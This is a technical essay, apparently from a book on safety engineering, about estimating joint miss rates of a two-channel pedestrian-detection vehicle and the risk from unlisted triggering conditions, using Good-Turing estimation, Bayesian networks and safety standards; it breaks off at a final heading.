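Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found that errors also tend to coincide when models use similar algorithms or start from the same *foundation model*, a large trained model that developers adapt to their own task. Their experiments used small datasets, and they did not try to make the models as accurate as possible. The results still suggest checking whether both channels in the vehicle use parts of one pretrained network, because that network's blind spots may reappear in both.

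In the two-channel vehicle, using different sensors helps most against failures with physical causes such as darkness, which affects lidar much less than the camera. The second sensor may add little protection for wheelchair users if both training sets contain few of them, because a wheelchair changes a person's outline in both the image and the point cloud. Separate training sets help only if they contain different conditions. If the lidar team copies its labels from camera images, it will also copy the annotators' omissions.

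### How much testing independence requires

The vehicle's team can test independence by counting joint misses. In the 30 staged crossings before retraining, the camera network missed the dummy 9 times, the lidar network missed it 3 times, and both missed it together twice. To find the number of joint failures expected by chance, Nogueira and colleagues multiply the two failure counts and divide by the number of tests, which here gives 9 × 3 ÷ 30 = 0.9.

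Two joint misses are more than the 0.9 expected under independence, but this is weak evidence of dependence. If the lidar network's three misses were scattered at random over the 30 crossings, at least two would coincide with camera misses 21% of the time. The test therefore gives no good reason to reject independence, but it does not confirm independence either, because a sample this small would probably fail to reveal even a fairly strong dependence.

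Joint misses are rare, so measuring their rate directly takes a very large test. By the rule of three, a team can show that a channel misses at most 0.25% of pedestrians if the channel misses none in about 1,200 encounters. If two channels both met this limit and the team could assume that their misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be at most about 6 per million. Showing that joint rate without assuming independence would take about 480,000 random encounters with no joint miss.

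Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data would justify this shortcut. The correlation between the channels' failures would have to be about as small as the channels' failure probability, and proving that takes roughly as many encounters as testing the whole system directly. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli also conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software, and they consider subjective arguments for it too weak.

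Testing can feasibly support a weaker claim. About 8,500 random encounters with no joint miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the joint miss rate is at most 351 per million. This test does not require assuming independence, and because the encounters are sampled at random, it also covers unlisted conditions.

### Choosing a model for shared failures

Until such evidence exists, the analyst has to choose how to represent shared failures in the calculation, and the result for the vehicle depends heavily on that choice.

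| Method | Joint misses per million | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 6 | Total miss rate of each channel |
| Beta factor of 0.14 | 353 | Total miss rate and the share of misses common to both channels |
| Separate calculation for each condition | 351 | Exposure of each condition and both miss rates under it |
| Worst case | 2,489 | Total miss rate of each channel |

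The *beta-factor model* assumes that a fixed fraction β of each channel's failures has a common cause that disables every channel, and that the rest are independent. With a miss rate p for each channel,

P(both miss) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)².

The analyst can choose a β of 0.14 to match the example only because they already know the answer. Werling and colleagues warn that such parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures, and recommend instead splitting the data by common cause wherever the team can identify one.

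For data gaps, β also changes with the networks and the streets. If retraining lowered both networks' miss rates under B to 0.001, the joint rate would fall to 251 per million, but a β of 0.14 would give 212. In the district where 5% of encounters belong to B, the joint rate would be 751, but the same β would give 934. A β taken from an earlier vehicle may therefore be too low for its successor, even if the successor is better.

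Two channels cannot miss a pedestrian together more often than either misses one alone, so the worst-case bound here is about 0.0025, the rate of a single channel. An analyst who uses this bound gives the second channel no credit. The bound holds however dependent the networks are, provided the channel rates are right, but it would make almost any redundant design look pointless.

If tests support independence under A and B but nobody can test C, the analyst can multiply the miss rates separately under A and B and use the worst case for C. That gives 1 + 100 + 500 = 601 per million. If the analyst decides that 30 crossings are too few to support independence under B, using the worst case there too raises the total to 1,501. Further joint tests under B could lower that estimate by 900 per million if they support independence.

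### BMW's three-sensor vote

Werling and colleagues' account of BMW's safety process includes an example that starts by assuming that sensors fail independently. The vehicle has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. With this rule, a single false detection cannot cause ghost braking and a single miss cannot prevent braking.

In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The formula (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2) gives miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, or about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the same person:

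P(vote fails) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011.

That is 1.1 in 100,000. The subtraction is needed because each of the first three terms includes the case in which all three sensors miss the person. Without using the system's structure, the team would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so assuming independence reduces the data required by a factor of about 100.

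A later example in the same paper uses the same counts but prints 1/1002 as 0.0001 instead of 0.001, and the other two values are also ten times too small. An analyst who copied these rates into the formula would get 1.1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times too low.

Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, because the three sensors work on different principles. A rare condition that affects all three could make failures far more common than calculated. Suppose such a condition occurs in 1 encounter in 1,000 and gives each sensor a 50% chance of missing the pedestrian. At least two of the three sensors then miss the pedestrian half the time, which adds 50 failures per 100,000 encounters to the calculated 1.1. The test of 1,000 encounters is unlikely to have revealed this, since it would include only one such encounter on average, and none 37% of the time.

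Radar and lidar algorithms sometimes struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it even though one sensor uses radio waves and the other uses light.

### The scene as a shared parent

This is one reason Werling and colleagues move from fault trees to Bayesian networks as a design matures. They consider fault trees useful for early indications of risk, but find them poorly suited to modelling common causes that emerge during development. Fault trees also allow only yes-or-no events, while BMW needs quantities such as the distance at which a sensor first detects an object. Converting a fault tree into a Bayesian network is straightforward, and parts of the network can remain fault trees.

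For the two-channel vehicle, the smallest useful network has three nodes. One node represents the scene, with A, B and C as its possible values. Arrows lead from it to "camera network misses" and "lidar network misses", which makes the scene their shared parent. The probability of any combination is

P(scene) × P(camera result given scene) × P(lidar result given scene).

Adding up the cases in which both networks miss gives 351 per million again. This matches the result of a fault tree in which each condition appears only once, so the new diagram adds no evidence. The diagram has no arrow between the two networks because it assumes that they miss people independently once the scene is known. If tests under B show more joint misses than this assumption predicts, the analyst can add another shared parent, such as "pram hides the body".

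The Bayesian network is more convenient for reasoning backward from a failure. The probability that the scene belonged to C is 12% if only the camera network missed the person and 71% if both networks did. When both fail, an investigator should therefore look for something missing from the list before blaming a known gap. These percentages depend on the figures for C, which are invented.

A larger network can also connect perception with the rest of the vehicle. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road more slippery. Late detections therefore coincide with long braking distances more often than they would by chance. An analyst who models visibility and friction separately underestimates the probability of a collision, even if each model is correct.

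BMW fits its performance models separately for each hazardous scenario, such as stationary objects. This removes the largest shared influence before the analyst estimates the remaining dependence.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A vehicle can have a further channel that estimates whether the current scene resembles the training data, rather than looking for pedestrians. If the scene does not resemble the data, the vehicle slows down or hands over control. Common designs measure how confident a network is, how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation, or how much several networks disagree. Such a detector does not need to identify what is unusual about a scene, so it could in principle respond to conditions that nobody has listed.

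In the calculation, the detector is another channel whose performance depends on the condition. Within each condition, the detector is assumed to be as likely to flag a missed pedestrian as any other pedestrian. The following shares are invented.

| Condition | Joint misses per million | Share of encounters flagged | Joint misses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| B | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| C | 250 | 50% | 125 |
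| All encounters | 351 | | 146 |

The detector prevents more than half of the joint misses. An analyst might test it on obviously strange images, find that it flags 95% of them and assume that the same rate applies everywhere. That analyst would expect only 18 joint misses to remain. The detector also raises about 28,000 alarms per million encounters, only about 205 of which involve a pedestrian whom both networks missed. If the vehicle brakes hard at every alarm, the detector adds to the hazard of ghost braking.

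The failures a detector can catch depend on what it examines. Some detectors rate the objects that a network has already reported. They can reject a false report, but they can't catch a missed pedestrian, because the network never reported one. To do that, a detector must examine the whole scene, for example by looking for lidar points that belong to no reported object.

A detector can also share the gap it is meant to reveal, in several ways:

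- It may rely on the pedestrian network's own internal representation. If that network represents a wheelchair user much like street furniture, the scene looks familiar to the detector too.
- A few training examples may make a condition look familiar before the network has learned to handle it. The vehicle's training set contains 240 images of people pushing wheeled objects at night, but they show only six people.
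- Every part of a scene may be common even if the combination is rare. A wheelchair user on a sunny street occupies a small part of an image that otherwise resembles thousands of training images.
- Networks that learned from the same data may agree on the same wrong answer. Giving the networks different starting weights hardly changed the error correlation in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments.

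Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted their test images by how uncertain the two networks were. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was close to 1 for the images on which they were most confident. For the least certain images, it fell to 0.45 for letters and 0.26 for photographs. A detector that uses low confidence to flag errors would therefore tend to miss the ones the networks are most likely to share. Gottschalk and colleagues do not report how many errors occurred among the confident images, so their share of all errors is unclear.

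The team should therefore test the detector on encounters in which both networks miss the person. It has recordings of only two such crossings under B, far too few to support a figure of 80%. It has none for C, and deliberately strange test images are no substitute because they cover only cases that someone has thought of. Until better evidence exists, the analyst should give the detector no credit under C. This makes the joint miss rate 271 per million, not 146, even if larger tests confirm the 80% under B.

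## Estimating what the list has missed

The figures for C, the unlisted conditions, are so far invented, yet C accounts for 250 of the 351 joint misses per million. An analyst who treats C as ordinary gets 101 per million, so the estimate depends heavily on conditions that make up only one encounter in a thousand.

### Three claims about completeness

A team that calls its analysis complete may mean that it has listed every way a network's output can be wrong. This is often feasible because the output has a fixed form. An object detector, for example, outputs a set of boxes, each with a position and a class, so it can only miss an object, report one that isn't there, misplace one or misclassify one. Late or intermittent reports are the same errors spread over time.

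A team cannot feasibly list every triggering condition in an open setting. The National Academies point out that a system in an open world will meet new kinds of objects even inside its operating domain. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) distinguish two ways a condition can be missed: the recordings do not contain it, or they contain it but nobody has described it. Studying the existing recordings more closely helps only in the second case.

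Finally, the team may mean that the unlisted conditions carry little risk. This is the claim that matters for safety, and it can be true even if the list is incomplete, but it is easy to overlook. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise the terminology of industry standards for emphasising risks from specifically identified hazards.

### Good-Turing estimation

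To judge the risk from C, the team first needs to know how often C occurs. Observed frequencies alone cannot provide this, because they divide all the probability among the kinds of encounter already seen and leave none for the rest. The total probability of the unseen kinds is the *missing mass*. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. They used the number of kinds seen exactly once:

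missing mass ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations.

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Consider a kind of encounter with probability p. The probability that it is absent from n encounters and then turns up in the next one is p × (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The probability that it turns up exactly once in n encounters is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.
3. These two results differ only by the factor 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare kind. Adding them up over all kinds gives, on average, nearly the same total.

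Suppose the team draws 10,000 pedestrian encounters at random from the vehicle's operation and sorts them into kinds. Twelve kinds appear once, five appear twice and two appear three times. The estimated missing mass is 12 ÷ 10,000 = 0.12%, close to the 0.1% assumed for C. If the team's list also includes conditions that never appeared in the sample, C is somewhat smaller than the missing mass.

The twelve kinds seen once are now on the list, but the networks have probably not learned them from so few examples. A related formula estimates their combined probability as twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by n, which gives 2 × 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1%. The team should treat these twelve kinds as suspected data gaps and not move them into A.

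The estimate is imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that its mean squared error can be as high as about 0.61 ÷ n. For 10,000 encounters, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, more than six times the estimate itself. The error is probably much smaller when few kinds appear only once. As a rough check, if the expected number of kinds seen once were 19, we would see 12 or fewer about 5% of the time, which suggests an upper limit of about 0.19%. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can reliably estimate a small missing mass to within a given percentage of its true value without assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed.

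### Where the estimate goes wrong

The formula assumes independent draws, so the team should count separate encounters rather than frames. It should also count the same roadworks only once, even if vehicles pass them repeatedly. If the team counts frames, none of the twelve rare kinds appears exactly once, and the estimated missing mass is zero.

The operating domain must also stay the same. A sample from June provides no estimate for January, and an estimate made before electric scooters became common would have been too low for the number of unseen kinds in later years.

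The estimate depends on how the team sorts encounters into kinds. The estimated missing mass is 100% if every encounter counts as its own kind, because all 10,000 kinds then appear only once, and zero if "pedestrian" is the only kind. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) show the effect of sorting on a related calculation in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They used a neural network to sort recordings of German motorway traffic into 64, 128 or 253 kinds. They then added an imaginary kind with a chosen frequency and simulated how many recordings a team would need to be 95% sure of seeing every kind, including the imaginary one.

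| Kinds in the catalogue | Recordings needed if the imaginary kind is 1 in 1,000 | Recordings needed if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 |

For the imaginary kind alone, the rule of three gives about 3,000 and 30,000 recordings. The first column rises steeply because finer sorting produces known kinds rarer than 1 in 1,000. The exact figures do not describe real traffic, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that lane changes were as common as staying in lane. They also call the results approximate because they ran far fewer simulations than their precision target required.

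Finally, the estimate depends on annotators noticing when a kind is new. If they can choose only "pedestrian" or "cyclist", they will file a person on an unfamiliar vehicle under one of these, and the estimate will be too low. It will also be too low if the team collects encounters by searching the networks' detections, because the sample omits everyone whom both networks missed. Inconsistent labels make the estimate too high, because an annotator who once writes "buggy" instead of "pram" creates a spurious kind that appears exactly once.

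### From exposure to risk

The missing mass is the probability that an unseen kind occurs, but risk also depends on what happens when it does. If the networks handle the missing 0.12% as well as ordinary encounters, it adds almost no joint misses. If each network independently misses half the people, it adds 300 per million, and if both miss everyone, it adds 1,200. The harm can also vary in severity. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares this to estimating lottery payouts from a million tickets. The sample would probably not include the grand prize, which matters most to players.

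Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, uses the Good-Turing estimate to measure risk in *fuzzing*, which tests a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no input has exposed an error, the estimate is an upper bound on the probability that the next one will. This holds if an input that exposes an error would count as a new kind. A pedestrian detector can also fail on familiar kinds, as it does under B, so the bound does not apply to the vehicle. Counting failures directly is more useful. If the vehicle goes through 10,000 random encounters without a joint miss, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 300 per million on the joint miss rate, however the team sorts the encounters.

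### Four groups of countermeasures

Conditions missing from the list are an example of what Gansch and Adee call ontological uncertainty, which more data of the same kind may not reduce. They use the example of two orbiting planets. If there were an unknown third planet, an astronomer could measure the positions of the first two more precisely and still have the wrong model. The astronomer would discover the third planet only when the other two departed from their predicted paths.

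They divide the countermeasures into four groups, which apply to the two-channel vehicle as follows:

| Group | What it involves | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Simpler designs and a narrower operating domain | No driving at night |
| Removal | Safety analysis during development, observation in use | HAZOP workshops and reviews of surprising encounters |
| Tolerance | Redundant parts with different weaknesses, components that report their own uncertainty | The second channel and a detector of unfamiliar inputs |
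| Forecasting | Estimates of the uncertainty that remains | Good-Turing estimation before release |

Gansch and Adee recommend starting with prevention, because it makes other measures unnecessary. They consider tolerance essential for unforeseen situations but doubt that it can do much about things missing from the model, since designers can build in only what they know. In the vehicle's invented figures, for example, the second channel prevents 99.9% of the camera network's misses in ordinary encounters but only half of those under C. Gansch and Adee place more hope in observing the system in use to deal with what the model is missing.

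### Searching for unknown triggering conditions

ISO 21448 lists factors that can trigger hazardous behaviour, but the list is not exhaustive. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, find that the standard provides no concrete method for discovering new ones. They propose searching for scenes that the known conditions do not explain:

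1. Experts draw a Bayesian network of the conditions they think cause a sensor to miss objects.
2. A program learns the probabilities in the network from 80% of the recorded data.
3. For each object in the other 20%, the program calculates how probable the observed result was under the known conditions. It then finds the share of training objects with results at least as improbable, which is the object's *p-value*.
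4. The program flags a scene if more than 5% of its objects have p-values below 5%.
5. Experts examine the flagged scenes and suggest what the network has left out.
6. The team adds each suggestion to the network and repeats the test. A fall in the number of flagged scenes supports the suggestion.

The researchers tested this on a car with four lidar sensors, driven mostly on European motorways. The initial network related missed objects to factors such as weather, reflections and how much of an object was hidden. The program flagged 3.68% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. In the run that flagged the most scenes for missed objects, the experts suggested explanations for 33 of the 62. These included dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions and cars loaded on a trailer.

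Adding traffic density reduced the number of scenes flagged for missed objects by about 25%, and the experts accepted it as a triggering condition. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving increased the number by 29%, so they rejected that suggestion. They could not test "cars loaded on a trailer" because the data had no labels for it.

This method helps move conditions from C to the list, but it does not measure what remains in C. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be incomplete even after many rounds, and that traffic density may only be correlated with some other cause. They also split the recordings at random, so the test data resembled the training data, and a condition that never occurred on those drives could not produce a flagged scene. For the two-channel vehicle, the team would also need labels made independently of both networks, because a person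 can be counted as missed only if someone has labelled them.

### Many rare surprises

Finding and fixing conditions one at a time may make little difference if there are very many of them. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary vehicles that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. Engineers test each vehicle for a billion miles and fix every problem they see.

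| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| What the test reveals | Each kind about 10 times | About 1% of the kinds |
| Distance between surprises after all fixes | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

Both vehicles meet about 1,000 surprises during the test, but they differ in how many kinds of surprise the engineers see exactly once. With 100 kinds, the engineers would probably see none exactly once. With 100,000 kinds, they would see about 990 exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate would be that 990 ÷ 1,000, or 99%, of future surprises will be of a new kind. A team can therefore look for signs of this problem by counting the kinds that appear only once in its own records.

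Koopman chose the figures as illustrations, so they are not evidence that real roads resemble the second column. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that a *heavy tail*, a very large number of rare events with a substantial combined probability, could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. Koopman's later essay is more definite, arguing that the number of rare situations is practically infinite, partly because many are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a stop sign on a fixed post means something different from one that a road worker holds and may soon turn round. Koopman adds that retraining does not always fix a problem that engineers have found.

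### Can an incomplete list be enough?

A complete list of hazards is probably impossible, because conditions combine, the world changes, and a test may reveal only a small share of the kinds of rare situation. But Koopman writes that safety never depended on catching every rare situation. Developers need to catch enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk. They can make an incomplete list sufficient in three ways.

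A manufacturer can narrow the operating domain. Banning night driving removes B and any part of C that occurs at night. Narrowing the domain works best if the vehicle can reliably tell when it is leaving it. A clock and a light sensor can detect nightfall, but a vehicle that must avoid snow has to recognise snow. The National Academies warn that such recognition may itself rely on an imperfect learned component. They also consider a warehouse far more predictable than a public road.

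The team can group conditions by effect. If the vehicle brakes for any solid object in its path, it does not matter whether the network classifies a wheelchair user as a pedestrian or as street furniture, so the team no longer needs to list every condition that causes confusion between the two. However, this policy causes more ghost braking, for instance if the network classifies a drifting plastic bag as solid.

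The team can also put a limit on the remainder without identifying what is in it. It can make its classification complete by adding a class for everything else, as C does. However, *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that dividing up the whole space of scenarios does not reduce the total testing effort. A limit of 351 per million takes 8,500 random encounters with no joint miss. A limit of one per million takes 3 million such encounters, and one per billion takes 3 billion, by which time the streets and the software will have changed. An incomplete list can therefore be enough only when the acceptable risk is high enough to check by testing.

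Koopman's own answer is remote assistance, in which the vehicle requests help from a person in situations it cannot interpret. This does little for a pedestrian already in the vehicle's path, because the assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. The vehicle also has to detect that it needs help, and learned components tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Assistants can also make mistakes. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin that illegally passed a stopped school bus in January 2026, and attributes the incident to the remote assistant.

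### Components without a bounded domain

All three measures are weaker for a general language model. The model accepts any text, so there is no operating domain to narrow unless a company restricts the model to a particular job, such as answering questions about train tickets. Its outputs also do not reduce to four failure modes, but developers can group them by effect if they can define a harm clearly enough to recognise it in any output.

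The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from such a definition. It assumes that developers have a checker that decides whether an output is catastrophic but takes too many resources to run on every output in use. Developers can train the model on catastrophic inputs that a team of testers finds, but users may try inputs that the testers never considered. The centre therefore wants to estimate the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution leads the model to a catastrophic output.

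Such an estimate does not require a list of dangerous inputs, but it applies only to the chosen distribution D. Some users of a language model, unlike pedestrians near a vehicle, search for inputs that make the system fail and share what they find. Their inputs are not independent, and the distribution of those inputs changes over time, so Good-Turing estimation and the rule of three cannot provide a lasting bound.

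These methods still work for narrower questions. If developers give a model the same prompt repeatedly, its answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so developers can estimate the probability that the next answer will be one they have not yet seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the Good-Turing estimate to relate the rate at which certain models invent arbitrary facts to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Neither result bounds the risk from everything that users might ask.

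### When to stop searching

In a workshop, before the team has any encounters to count, it can estimate how many conditions are missing by comparing lists that analysts made separately. Suppose one analyst lists 40 conditions, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's conditions. If the analysts worked independently and all conditions were equally easy to find, the second analyst also found about half of all the conditions, so the total is about 60. Together the analysts have listed 50, so about 10 are missing.

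If both analysts are camera engineers, they will tend to think of the same conditions. If their lists shared 28 conditions, the estimated total would be 43, of which they would already have listed 42. The National Academies recommend that several teams develop requirements independently, and regard good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. But teams can also agree because they have missed the same conditions.

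Once the team has recorded encounters, it can choose among several stopping rules:

| The team stops when | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The number of known kinds has almost stopped growing | A heavy tail may keep it growing indefinitely |
| The estimated missing mass is below a limit | Depends on how the team sorts encounters, and labelling errors distort it |
| Another round of searching would find too little for its cost | A cheap search may stop late and an expensive one too early |
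| No unseen kind can be more common than a limit | Many rarer kinds may together be common |
| The unlisted conditions contribute less than a set risk | Requires an assumption about how often the networks fail under them |

The team can use the Good-Toulmin estimate, described in *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), to predict how many new kinds another round would find. For a second sample of the same size, the estimate is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Here that gives 12 − 5 + 2 = 9 new kinds in the next 10,000 encounters, ignoring common kinds, whose contributions roughly cancel out.

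Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, favour a limit on the most common unseen kind. They allow each observation to show several conditions at once, as when a person pushes a pram in the rain. The limit then depends on how many conditions are possible. After 10,000 encounters, their formulas give these limits with 95% confidence:

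| Assumption about the possible conditions | Most common unseen condition occurs in at most |
|---|---|
| Only one condition is of interest, chosen in advance | 0.03% of encounters |
| At most 1,000 conditions exist | 0.10% of encounters |
| Their number has no limit, and encounters show three on average | 0.11% of encounters |

The first limit is the rule of three. In the last case, the researchers prove that no useful limit can depend on the sample size alone, because if enough conditions exist, any sample will miss some fairly common ones by chance. Their formula therefore also uses the average number of conditions per encounter in the data.

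They applied the method to cancer mutations. In the four cancer types shown, the number of known mutations kept growing almost linearly as researchers examined more tumours, so a team waiting for growth to stop would have continued indefinitely. Yet the calculated limits showed that each unseen mutation occurred in fewer than 5% of patients. In simulations with spurious rare kinds, this rule was also more stable than rules based on the missing mass. For the vehicle, the rule can exclude a single common omission but not Koopman's heavy tail, because a thousand unseen conditions that each occur in 0.01% of encounters could together affect up to 10% of them.

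A rule based on risk fits the fault tree best. Suppose the team allows C to contribute at most 50 joint misses per million encounters and assumes that both networks miss everyone in C. C may then make up at most 0.005% of encounters. To show this with 95% confidence, the team fixes its list and draws about 60,000 new random encounters, all of which must fit conditions on the list. Allowing one exception raises the required number to about 95,000. The team should choose the sample size in advance, because if it recalculates every day and stops at the first favourable result, that result may be due to chance.

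## Approving the analysis and revising it in service

Once the team stops searching for hazards, a reviewer has to decide whether the analysis is good enough for the vehicle to go on the road. The reviewer should not have worked on the analysis, because people who built a fault tree tend to overlook the same branches when they check it.

### What the reviewer should ask for

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Grounds for refusal |
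|---|---|---|
| The team has traced every hazard to conditions and data | For each network output in the tree, the conditions in which it occurs, with counts of training examples and test results | A basic event that says only "network wrong" |
| The channels fail independently within a condition | Joint tests under that condition | The team argues only that the sensors, developers or training sets differ |
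| The team has closed, guarded or excluded every known gap | A new test after retraining, a measured catch rate for the guard, or a reliable way to stay out of the condition | Retraining without a new test |
| The total includes an allowance for unlisted conditions | A random sample of encounters and a stated assumption about the miss rates | Unlisted conditions counted as ordinary ones |

The two-channel vehicle would not pass yet. Its record for B, pedestrians with wheeled objects at night, meets the requirement in the first row because it traces the gap to training images of only six people. But 30 staged crossings cannot support a claim that the two channels fail independently under B, and the gap is still open. The team can close it by retraining, guard it by showing that the lidar network catches enough of the camera network's misses, or exclude it by not driving at night.

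Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, used exclusion as a temporary measure for flooded roads in spring 2026. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. While it worked on a remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April. The cars had detected the water, so a lack of flood images in the training data would not explain their behaviour.

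A reviewer also needs a way to challenge claims that look well supported. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might not hold, in their templates for safety arguments. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, and an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. For example, five misses in 50 new crossings would rebut the claim that the camera network misses at most 1% of people under B. Discovering that every earlier crossing used the same pram would undercut the claim, even if the network had never missed.

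### What the standards leave open

Three documents are relevant to this review: ISO 21448 (2022), ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and the third edition of UL 4600 (2023), an American standard for autonomous products.

ISO 21448 requires quantitative *acceptance criteria*, which limit the remaining risk. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that the standard also requires *validation targets*, values that developers can measure to argue that the vehicle meets the criteria. The standard addresses both known triggering conditions and undiscovered hazardous scenarios, so it supports the reviewer's demands that the analysis trace the known conditions and include an allowance for the undiscovered scenarios.

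ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to machine learning, requires developers to report when a component meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. If the camera network misses its target only under B, the vehicle's designers need to know so that they can add a guard or exclude the condition. Such a report cannot cover C, the unlisted conditions, because developers can only describe limits they have found.

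UL 4600 calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues class the standard with approaches that set high-level objectives without prescribing how to meet them. A reviewer can therefore use it to demand evidence of independence, but it does not specify how many crossings would be enough.

Werling and colleagues, describing BMW's safety process, complain of a more basic omission. For vehicles that drive without constant supervision, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk limit down into performance targets for components but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 takes those targets as given.

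The problem is much easier when an attentive driver can correct the system's errors. In BMW's example of a lane-keeping system, a simple limit on steering force prevents any movement too violent for the driver to correct. The manufacturer can then set a target for the milder errors, such as one failure per 1,000 hours, and test the whole car against it on the road. Without a driver to correct errors, the acceptable failure rate is far too low to verify this way, so the manufacturer has to rely on evidence about the parts.

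The two-channel vehicle shows how much the missing step matters. Suppose the limit is 100 encounters per million in which both channels miss the pedestrian. Each channel may miss 1% of pedestrians if the channels fail independently, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but only 0.01% if they always fail together. These targets differ by a factor of 100, and a developer who receives only the vehicle limit cannot choose between them.

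BMW proposes simulating the whole system, including its uncertainties, to find which uncertainties affect the risk most. Werling and colleagues criticise the standards while promoting their own framework, but the arithmetic supports their criticism whether or not a manufacturer adopts that framework.

### Burton's causal model

Burton offers a way to organise the evidence, though not a formula for dividing the limit. In his model, a data gap leads to a hazard in three steps:

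1. A cause, such as limited training data, leaves an insufficiency in the trained model.
2. A triggering condition in the input exposes the insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output.
3. Later processing, such as a plausibility check or a comparison with another sensor, does not compensate for the error, and the learned system as a whole fails.

The model needs a definition of failure to start from. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague, because it leaves out the distance, how much of the person is visible and how many consecutive errors the vehicle can tolerate. Burton therefore writes the requirement as a contract. Whenever an input satisfies certain assumptions about the surroundings, the output must satisfy a guarantee. Nobody can prove this for every possible input, so the acceptance criterion applies to a probability instead:

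P(guarantee holds, given that the assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance criterion.

For the two-channel vehicle, the guarantee might be that at least one channel gives a usable report in time. With 351 joint misses per million, the probability of this is 0.999649. The vehicle would meet a criterion of 0.999 but not one of 0.9999.

Burton then distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | Example for the two-channel vehicle |
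|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the system's failure rate | Joint misses in a random sample of encounters |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies in the model | Each network's miss rate under B, and how often its misses come in unbroken runs |
| Measures during operation | The share of the camera network's misses that the lidar network catches |
| Measures during design | New recordings of people with wheeled objects, or a narrower operating domain |

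Each kind makes up for a weakness in another. Direct measurement includes unlisted conditions, but it requires very many encounters and does not explain the failures. Tests of the model under B explain some failures but do not cover conditions outside the test. Burton calls the remaining step from such results to the acceptance criterion a "leap of faith", which the developers should make as small as possible.

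He assesses the effect of operational measures by their *diagnostic coverage*, the proportion of errors they catch, and wants developers to argue it separately for each class of error. This matters for data gaps because the overall figure can overstate how well a measure works where it is most needed. In the running example, the lidar network catches 86% of all the camera network's misses but only half of those under C.

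Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector includes cases where the network misses people because it has not learned to recognise them. The remedy during design is a balanced training set, judged by how well it covers the operating domain, and the remedy during operation is comparison with other sensors. He lists no operational measure for some wrong classifications, so protection against them depends entirely on training.

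The paper sets no thresholds and does not apply the scheme to a real vehicle. Burton also expects that for many applications no convincing argument will be possible unless the developers restrict what the system has to do.

### What retraining does to the total

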